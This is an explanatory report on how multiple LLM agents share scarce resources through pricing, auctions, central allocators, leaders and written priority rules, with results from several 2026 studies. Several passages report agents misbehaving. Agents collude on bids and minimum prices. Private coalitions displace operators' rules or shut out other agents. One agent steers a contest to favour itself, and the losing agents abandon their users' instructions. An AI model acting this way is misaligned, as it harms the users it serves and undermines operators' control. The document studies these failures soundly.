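A congestion price charges each user for the delay that user causes others. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) uses such prices to divide work among models. On the two simulated roads, each extra driver adds 1.6 minutes to everyone else's trip on that road. With 47 drivers on one road, each would pay for a total of about 74 minutes of delay to the other 46. A driver who moved to the road with three drivers would pay for about five minutes in total.

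A toll based on these costs would give the agents another reason to leave the jam. But it would spread demand only if they responded to it, and they had already passed up a saving of almost 69 minutes.

Even at the right prices, two options can cost exactly the same, so agents can't use price to choose between them. This is a particular problem for copies, which will overload one option if they all break the tie the same way. The routing paper notes that the best overall result may require agents to choose randomly among tied options. The alternative is to update the price after every booking, as the simulated freight market did with its capacity figures.

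Commercial AI services already use rough versions of congestion pricing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites discounts for work that can wait, reserved capacity and paid priority. These prices make users pay to claim urgency, which discourages false claims but favours users with more money. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) warns operators not to adopt a pricing policy based on a simulation alone, because the policy can affect users directly.

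Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a system that divides a resource among agents in proportion to their bids. If agents treat the price as fixed, the system is fully efficient. If they account for their own effect on the price, it still achieves at least three-quarters of the maximum possible value. Agents can also cooperate to push the price down.

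In one game, two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each valued the whole resource at 2. When both pursue only their own interest, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, for a profit of 2 × ½ − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9. The researchers explained this advantage in the prompt, and the agents lowered their bids together. If both bid 0.1, the resource would be just as scarce, but its price would be 80% lower. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total of all bids did not reach the best joint outcome, so publishing only the total may make this kind of cooperation harder.

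### Letting agents agree on the rules

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on practices and protocols, but cautions that this depends on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. *CoopEval* (2026) describes a more formal procedure in which each agent proposes a contract or a mediator, and the group chooses one by a vote in which agents can approve several proposals.

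Agents may propose rules that favour themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, they agreed to hold a speed contest. The agent assigned Rust expected to win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but the users had not agreed to it.

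Private agreements can also displace the operator's rules. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five programming agents bid for time on one shared machine and could send private messages before voting on the order. The prompt made bids the main basis for deciding, but agents running on recent models also built up debts, reputations and standing agreements to take turns. Agents running on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zai, formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they had memory of earlier rounds and in none when they didn't.

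Turn-taking between bidders can be a sensible way to share a machine, but it also resembles bid rotation, a form of collusion in which companies take turns winning contracts. In 2–6% of rounds, agents running on three of the eight models formed coalitions that shut others out. The researchers have not yet compared these arrangements with a central scheduler, so it isn't clear whether they helped or harmed the group.

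Agents can use a channel meant for coordination to collude, as Anthropic's pricing agents did when they agreed on minimum prices. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with a private channel often planned to collude but didn't carry out the plan. An auditor therefore has to check what agents do as well as what they write.

### One agent for everyone

Ezaki and colleagues propose a coordinating AI for problems like their two-server task. It would assign jobs one at a time and subtract each from the remaining capacity before placing the next. They suggest comparing the coordinator with a simple scheduling program, which would show whether the task needs an AI.

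*Worse Together* tests a central agent in less tidy situations. Its 77 scenarios cover four kinds of shared resource: a budget for overnight AI jobs, a queue for adding changes to software before a release, a full clinic calendar, and a group food order or trip booking. Each scenario compares a single agent serving every user with a team with one agent per user. In the table, the budget and release figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figure is the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

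| Shared resource | Model | One agent for all | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| AI budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Cutting off messages between agents reduced the budget results to 7% for Opus and 2% for Sonnet. But in the clinic, Opus teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still share notes on patients' records.

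These results show the value of pooling requests more than the harm of running every agent on the same model. Each team used a single model, so the study had no mixed teams for comparison, and many of the failures weren't caused by crowding. In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the request, but had received it in time in only 47–67% of cases.

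### A leader or a written rule

A team may not need a central agent if its members know the priorities. Paliskara and colleagues tried several kinds of help in the hardest release scenario, where four changes needed 130 minutes of testing on a machine available for 105 minutes.

| Help given to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| A leader with no written guidance | 38% | 44% |
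| A priority order, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| A priority order and a leader | 45% | 67% |
| A priority order and a leader told to drop the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
| One agent for all users, no priority order | 79% | 79% |

The rows with a priority order had only about five runs each, so small differences mean little. A leader without guidance made results worse, while the priority order alone was enough for Opus. Sonnet agents did well without a leader (95%) when they were also told to drop the last change. The single agent wasn't given the priority order, so its 79% doesn't show how well a central agent would do with it.

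Written instructions also helped in the clinic. The best set required agents to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rates rose to 95% for Opus and 92% for Sonnet, higher than those of single agents without these instructions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule works better when someone is responsible for it. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the model was Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program.

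A group chat and peer review among the agents did not reliably close this gap, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to publish a safety specification and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Unlike an instruction to everyone, naming a lead gives one copy a different role from the rest. Naming a lead without the specification worked for three of the five models, and the specification alone helped modestly and unevenly. Teams with a lead more often tested the finished program, while the specification seems to have made individual programmers more cautious.

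### What a central allocator puts at risk

A single mistake by a central allocator can affect every agent. If it relies on an outdated capacity report, it can send every job to the wrong server. If it stops working, the agents need a fallback, and copies with the same fallback may crowd together again. Giving each agent a private random number in advance would reduce that risk, provided the model uses it.

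The allocator also has power over whose work gets done. In the budget experiment, leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight. They were also told that giving someone nothing was "a normal, defensible outcome". That can be right for the group, but a user who gets nothing has to trust the ranking. An allocator that belongs to one of the users could favour its owner, and it may need to see confidential details of everyone's work. A published priority order lets users check the allocator's decisions.

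### Who can impose the rules

A service operator can act alone when all demand passes through a system it controls. It can add a queue, limit requests, charge more at busy times or show live capacity, whatever models the agents run on. GitHub could limit retries between its own services without changing any outside agent.

An operator can sometimes enforce good coordination as well. In the food-order and booking experiment, reserving the final purchase for a leader barely helped. Paliskara and colleagues then had the platform block the purchase until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed Opus cases, the team of agents honoured the request 73% of the time with this block and 46% without it.

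Developers have to build coordination rules into agents that choose among services with different owners, because no single operator sees all the demand or can direct it. They also have to make agents respond to prices and keep to agreements. Some rules require action from both service operators and agent developers. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, each service states which requests are safe to repeat, because repeating a search is harmless but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. The agent's developer must then make the agent follow that information.

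Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may have no leader or written guidance, and recommend research on training agents to consider each other and each other's users. Shared text is even harder to manage because nobody controls everything that enters the web. An editor can assign a different plot to each of fifty agents, but only for stories the editor commissions.
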